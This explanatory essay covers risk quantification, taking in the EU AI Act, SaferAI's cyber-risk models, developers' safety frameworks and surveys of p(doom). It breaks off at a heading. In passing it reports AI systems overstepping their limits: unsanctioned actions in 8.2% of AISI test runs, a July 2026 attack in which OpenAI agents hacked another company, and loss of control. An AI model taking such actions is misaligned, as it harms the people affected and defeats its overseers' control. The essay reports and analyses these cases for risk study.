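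Sunstein and others treat such figures as a measure of what is lost by setting priorities out of fear. The study does not show that fear was the cause, because lobbying, old laws and divided budgets also keep money where it does little good. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling pointed out that many of the expensive environmental measures in this research had never come into force. The calculation also counts every death equally. Someone who gives more weight to imposed risks would reject that, and could justify paying two or even ten times as much to prevent an imposed death. The largest differences in research of this kind are much harder to justify, because some measures cost thousands of times more than others per year of life saved.

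### Separating errors from values

One way to tell whether someone's ranking rests on a factual error or on other concerns is to ask whether she would change it if she learned the correct figures. A man who thinks accidents kill as many people as disease is mistaken, and if he wants the government to prevent as many deaths as possible, the statistics should change his priorities. A woman who opposes a waste site because her town bears the danger while other towns get the electricity may accept every number in the official assessment and still object.

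League members may have ranked nuclear power first because they disagreed with the experts about facts, values, or both. They did not overestimate the deaths in an average year, so correcting that figure would not lower nuclear power's rank. Many of them may have thought a disaster was much more likely than the Reactor Safety Study estimated, which would be an error if the study was right. But the Lewis panel thought the study's uncertainty ranges were too narrow, so League members had some reason not to accept its estimate. Any members who believed the study and still ranked nuclear power first because an accident could kill thousands would be disagreeing with the experts about values.

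Even the preference for chosen risks often depends on facts as well as values. Sunstein argues that few risks are simply voluntary or involuntary, and that what matters is how well people understand a risk and how much they would have to give up to avoid it. An airline passenger chooses to fly but has no control over the plane. A family breathing a city's polluted air could move, but they would have to leave their jobs and friends. Residents who believe they can't avoid a danger that a cheap filter would remove are mistaken about a fact, although their objection to imposed risks may be sound.

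Similarly, people may want to be the one driving because they prefer to be in control or because they believe it makes them safer. The preference can't be false, but the belief can, because it is a claim about accidents. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 88% of a group of American students rated themselves safer than the group's median driver, which can be true of at most half of them.

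People also tend to interpret facts to fit their values. Kasperson told the committee that people who like a technology see its benefits as high and its risks as low, while those who dislike it see the reverse, and that people select information that fits the views of their group. Someone who distrusts big companies may therefore overestimate the probability of an accident at a plant and give that probability as her reason for opposing it. Correcting her estimate may not change her position. Analysts have preferences and professional loyalties too, so their judgments should be checked for the same bias.

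Disagreements about trust are often factual, but both sides may lack the facts. For example, an analyst assumes that technicians will service a plant's two pumps separately, and a neighbour suspects that they won't. Someone has to check the plant's maintenance records to settle this. Better statistics on pump failures at other plants would not settle it, and neither would a survey of the neighbour's attitudes.

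## Calculating expected harm from AI systems

Analysts of nuclear plants could at least count how often a pump failed. AI systems have few comparable records, and last year's failures may be a poor guide to how this year's model will fail. The people who write rules for AI have nevertheless adopted the engineers' definition of risk.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that build or use AI. The framework defines risk as a composite measure of an event's likelihood and the magnitude of its consequences (Banerjee and Raju, 2026, *CENTRY*). Article 3(2) of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*). The Act's wording is almost the same as that of ISO/IEC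 Guide 51, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call the root of many international product safety standards.

A "composite" or "combination" could be a product, but the words would also fit Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios, each with a probability and consequences. Banerjee and Raju choose the product and define AI risk as the expected value of the harm. They add that this risk depends on more than the AI model, because the same model may do more harm in one setting, or to one group of users, than in another.

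### What counts as one event

The probability in the definition depends on what the analyst treats as a single event. Gasiola and colleagues compare this to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which may mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day. In the second case, it is almost certain to rain at some point.

Their example for AI is a social media platform on which each post can slightly affect a user's mental health. Any one post is unlikely to do harm, but the harms add up over many posts and users. Suppose a platform has 50,000 users who each see 20,000 posts a year, and each post has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the user lose a night's sleep.

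| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| One post costs a user a night's sleep | 0.001% |
| A particular user loses at least one night's sleep in a year | 18% |
| Somebody on the platform loses a night's sleep in a year | practically 100% |

All three figures describe the same platform. A company that wants a low rating will prefer the top row, and Gasiola and colleagues call such a choice "risk hacking". This worries them because the Act leaves much of the assessment to companies. For example, a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses can escape the stricter rules if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk.

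The expected value is harder to manipulate in this way. A billion posts at 0.00001 nights each come to 10,000 lost nights a year, and so do 50,000 users at 0.2 nights each. The company can make the harm look small only by giving the figure for a single post without multiplying it by the number of posts. But adding up the nights treats them all as equally harmful. If a few hundred users lose most of them, the total may greatly understate the harm.

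A company can also benefit from collecting little data about harms. If it estimates probabilities only from observed frequencies, a harm that nobody has yet recorded gets a probability of zero. A Bayesian analyst avoids the zero by starting from a prior estimate, but then has to defend that estimate. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for estimates under several interpretations of probability.

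### Severity before probability

Gasiola and colleagues doubt that expected value fits the rest of the Act, which bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk ones and leaves most others alone. They think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator looks at how bad the harm could be and considers its probability only if the harm is serious enough.

The order in which a regulator considers probability and size of harm can change the result. Suppose she scores harm in points. A chatbot has a 50% chance each year of doing 10 points of harm, and a camera system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing 10,000 points. Their expected harms are 5 and 1. If the regulator controls every system with an expected harm above 3, she controls the chatbot and ignores the camera system. If she first sets aside every system that could do less than 1,000 points of harm, she ignores the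 chatbot and examines the camera system. If she first sets aside every system with less than a 1 in 100 chance of doing harm, she never examines the camera system.

Gasiola and colleagues support their reading that legislators put severity first by citing the Act's ban, with exceptions, on police use of live biometric identification in public places. The ban applies regardless of the probability of harm, but this does not prove their reading. A camera that scans a crowd interferes with the privacy of nearly everyone in it, so legislators may have thought the harm both serious and almost certain. The list of high-risk uses is better evidence, because legislators chose uses that could cause serious harm and then treated low probability as a reason for an exception.

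An expected value also needs a unit. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, but the European Commission said in its impact assessment that it could not express the effect on those rights in money. Courts sometimes do put a price on such effects. For example, one ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent outside the EU. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms on a coarse scale instead, since people can often agree that one interference with rights is worse than another without agreeing on a price for either.

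### Averaging levels of severity

A ranking says which harm is worse but not by how much, and an average needs to know how much. A survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on the severity of AI risks gives a scoring example with five levels, 1 being the mildest. The probabilities are 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the average is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.15 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 5 = 2.55$$

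The worst level contributes 0.25 of the 2.55, or about 10%. This arithmetic treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as equal to the step from level 1 to level 2, which would be strange if level 1 meant a few injuries and level 5 meant a catastrophe. Suppose instead that each level is ten times as bad as the one below.

| Level | Probability | Contribution, equal steps | Contribution, tenfold steps |
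|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.60 | 3 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.90 | 30 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.60 | 150 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.25 | 500 |
| Total | 100% | 2.55 | 683.2 |

The worst level now supplies about 73% of the total, although no probability has changed.

The choice of scale can also reverse a ranking. A second risk that is certain to do level 3 harm scores 3 with equal steps, which makes it worse than the risk in the table. With tenfold steps it scores 100, about a seventh of the score for the risk in the table. The scale also determines which probabilities are worth arguing about. If the chance of level 5 is 1%, and the other 4% belongs to level 1, the score falls by 6% with equal steps and by 59% with tenfold steps. Readers of an average severity score therefore need to know what the levels stand for, because the average has no clear meaning if the levels only rank harms by severity.

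### From a benchmark score to expected damage

Most published numbers about the dangers of AI models measure what a model can do. A *benchmark* score, for instance, measures how well a model does on a standard set of tasks that testers give to different models. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, object that capability is a source of risk, not the risk itself. A benchmark score is therefore an input to a risk calculation.

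*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), also from SaferAI, describes how to get from one to the other in six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cyberattacks.

1. The analysts choose scenarios. The types of attacker, target and attack they started from could make 560 combinations, and they settled on nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.
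2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The probability is broken down further into the stages of an attack, like one branch of an event tree.
3. They estimate each quantity for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. They choose benchmarks that test relevant skills.
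5. Experts estimate how much each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. A computer combines the estimates.

The expected damage in a year is

$$N \times a \times p \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ the attempts per attacker, $p$ the probability of success and $d$ the damage from each success. Here is an invented case in which criminals lock a company's files and demand a ransom.

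| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 60 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of then locking the files | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $97 million |

AI multiplies no single input by more than 1.5, but it multiplies the expected damage by almost five. Errors also multiply. If all six of the experts' figures in the right-hand column are 20% too high, the result is about three times what it should be. Someone who tests a model on each skill separately and finds only modest help could miss the combined effect, so the calculation is worth doing even if its result is rough.

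### Measured inputs and experts' judgements

The inputs to the cyberattack study came from very different kinds of evidence.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attackers, attempts, success and damage without AI | Past records and case studies, reviewed by an expert |
| Tasks that a model can solve | Test results |
| Difficulty of tasks in the Cybench benchmark | Time the fastest human team needed |
| Difficulty of tasks in the BountyBench benchmark | Language models' rankings, partly checked by an expert |
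| Effect of a model's skill on attackers, attempts, success and damage | Judgements by experts, or by language models playing experts |

The only direct measurements of AI are the results of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software weaknesses that a model has to find, exploit or repair. Experts use their judgement to estimate everything between solving a puzzle and damaging a company. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group would be to write a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest its AI model could solve. Some of the scenarios begin with deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests, so the experts have to extrapolate from skill at hacking for those steps.

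Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, then revised them after discussion. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. So the estimates vary most for the most capable models, which people most want to know about.

To cover all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked language models to play the part of experts. The models' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities often implied much smaller effects. Their ranges were also narrower, especially for very capable AI. This is a warning sign, because human experts' ranges often turn out to be too narrow already. Agreement between the two groups shows at most that language models can imitate experts, because nobody knows the right answers yet.

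The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues includes a small test of the review process. The researchers altered 3 of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, along with their stated reasons, and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three altered figures. This shows that he read carefully and could recognise figures that looked wrong to him. The test is weak evidence that the other nine were right, because it involved one reviewer and large alterations would be easier to catch than ordinary mistakes.

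The stages of an attack also bring back the problem of the two pumps. Suppose half of the criminal groups are skilled and succeed at each of three stages 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. The average at every stage is 50%, and an analyst who multiplies the averages gets 12.5%. The real proportion of attempts that succeed is

$$\frac{0.8^3 + 0.2^3}{2} = 26\%$$

or about twice as much, because the groups that pass the first stage are mostly the skilled ones. Experts can avoid the error by estimating each stage on the assumption that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) sets up its probabilities in this way. In the example, the experts would have to give 50% for the first stage, 68% for the second and 76% for the third, which is not easy to judge by feel.

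### What the combined estimate means

Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. According to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the method turns each probability estimate into a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. In a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then picks a random value from every curve, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times.

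The output looks like a risk curve, but its spread comes from the experts' doubt about the inputs, not from good and bad luck in a particular year. If 10% of the simulated results lie above $200 million, the experts' estimates imply a 10% chance that the long-run *average* is above $200 million. The chance that next year's damage exceeds $200 million may be higher or lower. The two chances will be close when attacks are frequent and each does limited damage. They will be far apart for an attack on a power grid that might happen once in 50 years, because the damage is zero in nearly every year.

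AI available at the time of the study raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and a model that could reliably solve every benchmark task would have raised it considerably further. No single factor explained the increase in every scenario. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. They published them so that other experts can identify which numbers they dispute. Nuclear engineers make the same argument for probabilistic risk assessment. The estimates can also be publicly checked against reported losses. If the calculation implies ten times as much damage and reported losses barely change, the difference needs an explanation, although better defences might be part of it.

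Cyberattacks are an easy case for the method because companies and police have recorded so many of them. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks gives little more than an upper limit on their frequency. For loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, the method lacks its usual starting point, because the risk does not exist without AI. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for harms that build up gradually through society, such as job disruption.

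### Rough bands instead of precise figures

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to cover a much wider range of dangers. They first explain why the engineers' method doesn't suit an AI model. An analyst can combine the known failure rates of a power network's generators, lines and breakers, but a neural network does not divide into parts like these. It can also fail in ways that nobody designed into it, as when it achieves a goal by a route its developers did not foresee, and they may alter it between assessments.

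Their assessors therefore go through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access to the world and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it alone reached its highest plausible level. They consider harm from incompetence, such as a model giving wrong medical advice, and harm from competence, such as a model carrying out a dangerous plan well. Ordinary accuracy tests are better at detecting incompetence than dangerous competence.

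The assessors then trace a path from the system to the harm and choose one band for the harm's likelihood and another for its severity. The bands span orders of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Rough bands avoid false precision but leave a wide range of expected values. Suppose an assessor puts a disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, and the deaths it would cause between 1,000 and 10,000. The expected toll is then somewhere between

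$$0.0001 \times 1{,}000 = 0.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 10$$

deaths a year. That is enough to separate this danger from one that kills 1,000 people a year, but not from one that kills 3. The assessor still has to choose the bands by judgement as well. Tests and reference examples help, but for a disaster without precedent they may not show that she has chosen the right one.

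### What a test frequency says about ordinary use

Some AI tests produce frequencies. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those test conditions was probably between about 4.5% and 14%.

The result shows that such actions happen and that, at least in those conditions, they are more common than one in a million. Testers can also run another model through the same tasks and compare the rates.

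But 8.2% is not the probability that an ordinary user will suffer harm. To estimate expected harm, an analyst also needs to know how many tasks people give the model, how many of them resemble the test, how often an unsanctioned action does damage, and how much damage it does. Suppose people give a model 100 million tasks a year and each damaging action costs $10,000.

| Tasks that resemble the test | Unsanctioned actions that do damage | Expected damage per year |
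|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $82,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | $8.2 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | $820 million |

The test result is the same in every row, but the expected damage varies by a factor of 10,000. These figures are also based on a fixed cost of $10,000. If one action in a million could disable a hospital's computers, that action might contribute more to the expected damage than all the others combined, and 122 runs would almost certainly not include it.

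The choice of event matters here too. A company that puts the model into a situation like the test 50 times a year has a 98.6% chance of at least one unsanctioned action, if the test rate carries over. The rate in daily work could be far lower, because testers often build situations that tempt a model to misbehave. It could also be higher, because ordinary users may give a model more access, or watch it less closely, than testers do. Touzet and colleagues warn that watching a model in a laboratory is unlikely to settle how it will behave elsewhere. Records from actual use would help most, if the company collects and shares them.

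### How developers state the risk they will accept

An estimate of expected harm is useful for a decision only if someone has said how much harm is acceptable. Murray and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that sets such a limit. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will handle the most serious dangers of their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored these frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. None of the twelve companies stated its tolerance for risk as probability multiplied by severity.

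Some did give a size. xAI set a threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI called a harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it was unclear what probability of such harm the company would accept. These companies describe risk by the size of the harm, much as the resident below the dam does. A 1 in 100 chance per year of 1,000 deaths has an expected toll of 10 deaths a year, while a 1 in a million chance has an expected toll of 0.001. A developer could accept either risk without contradicting a threshold based only on the size of the harm.

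NVIDIA's framework scored risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability", but Stelling and colleagues found no link between the scores and particular scenarios. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and explicitly set no acceptance criteria for the risk that a model's aims might differ from its makers'.

Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks overall scores between 8% and 34%, but those scores depend on their choice of criteria. Most of them work at SaferAI, which promotes quantitative risk modelling and helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. It is easier to verify that the frameworks state no probability, since anyone can read them. The survey covers what the companies published, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. It also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026.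 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a broader review from that April, still listed the use of capability thresholds in place of statements of likelihood and severity as an open problem.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a rule that a developer must have certain safeguards in place if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the harm itself, such as a maximum expected loss or a maximum probability of disaster. Developers mostly use capability thresholds and have reasonable grounds for doing so.

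Companies can test a model's capabilities before releasing it and easily repeat the tests on the next model, but nobody can test whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. Cohere, another of the twelve companies, left the risk of AI systems acting or copying themselves autonomously out of its framework, partly because it thought studies of how likely such harm is were immature. Murray and colleagues also warn against relying on their own exact figures. A company that had to show an expected loss below a legal limit could adjust a few uncertain inputs until the result fell below it. In the ransom example, lowering each of the six figures in the right-hand column by 20% would cut the expected damage from $97 million to about $25 million, and an outsider would find it hard to prove any one of those changes unreasonable.

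Advocates of risk modelling reply that the same capability can carry very different risks. Suppose a model raises the chance that a cyberattack succeeds from 1% to 2%, and each successful attack causes $1 million in damage. If anyone can download the model and criminals use it in 1,000 attacks a year, it adds $10 million to the expected annual damage. If the developer admits only vetted customers and criminals use it in 10 attacks a year, it adds $100,000. A capability test gives the same result in both cases. It also cannot show whether the safeguards are sufficient, because no one has said how much remaining harm is acceptable.

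A capability threshold also implies a judgement about acceptable risk, even if nobody writes it down. A developer who requires strict security at one level of skill but not at the level below has decided that the risk at the lower level is tolerable. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't examine this judgement unless the company states it, and that an explicit tolerance would make it easier to notice when a company relaxes its standards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also allowed the companies to take competitors' safeguards into account. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little risk if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without such safeguards. This may be true of each company in turn even as the total risk keeps rising.

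Vague thresholds are also hard to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a court would struggle to decide whether a model gave an attacker "meaningful uplift" if the company never said how much help is meaningful. A measurable capability threshold would solve this problem just as well as a risk threshold, probably at lower cost.

The two kinds of threshold can work together. Stelling and colleagues want companies to keep their capability tests but to justify each threshold with a risk model that shows why the remaining danger is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine calculated probabilities with fixed requirements that apply regardless of the calculated result. Suppose a regulator will tolerate an expected $50 million a year in damage from one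 kind of attack. Most experts think a model would push expected damage above this limit once it can solve task 20 on a list of 40 tasks ordered from easiest to hardest, but the most worried expert says task 12. The regulator can require stronger safeguards for any model that can solve task 12. Developers then have a test they can run, and if evidence later shows that the worried expert was wrong, the regulator knows which estimate to change.

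## Can a probability of AI catastrophe serve as a rough gauge?

Nobody can test whether AI will end humanity, so people who discuss that danger often give a personal probability, called *p(doom)*, that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Researchers had shared such figures among themselves for years before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused leading AI companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

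Other well-known people had given similar figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning computer scientist, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. But an airline passenger would get off a plane if its manufacturer said it had a 10% chance of crashing.

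A cautious reader might treat p(doom) like a crude thermometer, which can be five degrees out and still show that a room is warmer than yesterday, or closer to freezing than to boiling. Such a reader would want to know whether p(doom) was rising and whether it was closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, but would not care whether it was 8% or 12%.

A thermometer can serve as a rough gauge because it always measures the same quantity on the same scale, and its owner reads the same instrument each time. Its liquid responds to little besides heat. Someone has also checked it against a better thermometer, so the owner knows roughly how large its error is. A constant error matters less than a varying one, because a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still measures changes in temperature correctly.

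### One word for several disasters

AI Impacts, a research group, regularly surveys AI researchers. Its main question about catastrophe, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in the latest round was 10%. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superhuman AI, described this as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". But the researchers' 10% also covers futures in which people survive and permanently lose control of their affairs, which Scher's wording leaves out.

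*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from lesser disasters. A catastrophe that killed billions and destroyed every government would not be extinction if some people survived, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how the survivors die. Other studies use much lower thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a panel's estimates for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses.

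| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| The 272 experts | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 |
| AI Impacts' median researcher | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Next decade | Over 10% |

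A computer failure that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would meet the first two definitions. A headline writer could call each of the four rows "the chance of an AI catastrophe."

Deadlines also change as people repeat the figures. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade" in September 2026. A summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gives it as "by 2030", a few lines after quoting the original wording. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 is equivalent to about 22% over ten years.

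Some estimates also depend on a condition. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with him, but expected regulation with a probability of 50% and thought it would cut the risk to 10%, would have an overall p(doom) of

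$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 40\%$$

She and Williams would agree about the danger of unregulated AI and still report different numbers.

### From 5% to 10%

These differences matter less if one group asks the same question every time. AI Impacts comes closest to this. It ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical from round to round. In 2023 the median answer to the main question about catastrophe was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for that round.

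So the median doubled, while the mean rose by only about an eighth. One likely reason is that people answer such questions in round numbers. In a group of 101 people, if 51 say 5% and 50 say 10%, the median is 5%. If one person switches from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. The real survey was almost as evenly split. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and with a sample that size, chance alone could shift that share by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. One can reasonably conclude that researchers had become somewhat more worried, but not that they thought the danger had doubled.

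The wording of the question can also move the median by as much as a year of AI progress appears to have done. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers in the 2023 survey were asked how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same disaster. Their median was 10%, twice the median for AI advances causing it in any way. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances might cause the disaster, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual need have been inconsistent, but the group's answer clearly depended on what the question brought to mind. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes a similar result from the study. Depending on the wording,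 between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents saw a chance of about 10% or more of extinction or severe disempowerment, but only 38% gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes when asked how good or bad advanced AI would be.

Wording has an even larger effect on dates. In the latest round, the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so wide. If each wording has the same effect in every round, a change between rounds can still be informative, as with the thermometer that always reads five degrees too high. But people should compare each answer only with earlier answers to the same question.

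Some evidence suggests that the answers respond to real change. As AI systems improved, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The estimated probability of catastrophe also rose between 2023 and 2024, but that might have been because the news was more alarming or because worried colleagues had become more outspoken, and the survey cannot separate these causes. The survey is also slow. The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the July 2026 attack in which some 700 of OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company.

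### Who answered, and how far apart they were

In 2023, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI venues to take its survey, and about 10% replied. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. The answers of those who did not reply are unknown, but if they would have given 10% on average, the mean for everyone invited would be about 10.8% instead of 18.3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 study, found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, although researchers who worry more about AI may still be more likely to reply than others of the same age and specialty.

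Critics and defenders of the survey disagree about how serious these problems are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 question was framed, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* replied that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate the method's robustness.

An average also does not show how much the respondents disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. If people's readings of the same thermometer differed this much, nobody would trust the average. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the chance of catastrophe before 2050 at 60% to 80%, while others called the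 risk low and some said too little is known to estimate it.

Close agreement would not prove accuracy either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers centred on 10% and varied much less than the researchers' had. But the models learned from overlapping collections of text, much of it written by people who had seen such estimates, so their answers are far from independent.

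Measuring the error requires comparing the estimates with what happens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI, which makes their calibration hard to check. Only extinction itself could show that a low estimate of its probability was badly wrong, and nobody would be left to record it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

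In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability of AI existential catastrophe. One of the three ways a forecaster can persuade a sceptic, they say, is to count similar past events, as an insurer counts car accidents. But they argue that human extinction through AI has no suitable reference class, because the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution provide very little evidence about whether anyone will build superhuman AI or lose control of it.

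She could also derive the probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory exists for technology companies and governments. She would therefore have to rely on her own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to trust without past cases or a theory to support it.

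Their main evidence is a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The estimates below are for AI causing extinction by 2100.

| | Lowest quarter, at most | Median | Highest quarter, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting specialists | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations, they found speculation about what AI might do and hardly any quantitative models.

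Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good track record on other questions would do little to support an estimate of AI catastrophe. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never reports less than 1%, so she greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers. If the two forecast different events with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, they would need around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better by one common scoring rule, and around a trillion by another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect such exaggeration from experience.

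That conclusion is too strong. An overall score hides the rare events among the ordinary ones, but a sceptic can look at the rare ones separately. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, she has either been unlucky or exaggerated, because an honest 1% would produce that record only

$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

of the time. A few hundred forecasts are therefore enough to expose someone who regularly says 1% when the truth is one in a million. They would concern wars, elections or ordinary accidents, however, and the objection that skill at predicting these may not carry over to AI still stands.

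Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Policymakers may misread the figures. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

The burden of proof is central to their argument. They think a government needs reasons its citizens can examine before it restricts what people may do, so anyone who wants restrictions has to justify the probability estimate. One reader commented on the essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two authors can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make matters worse.

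### Hickman's reply

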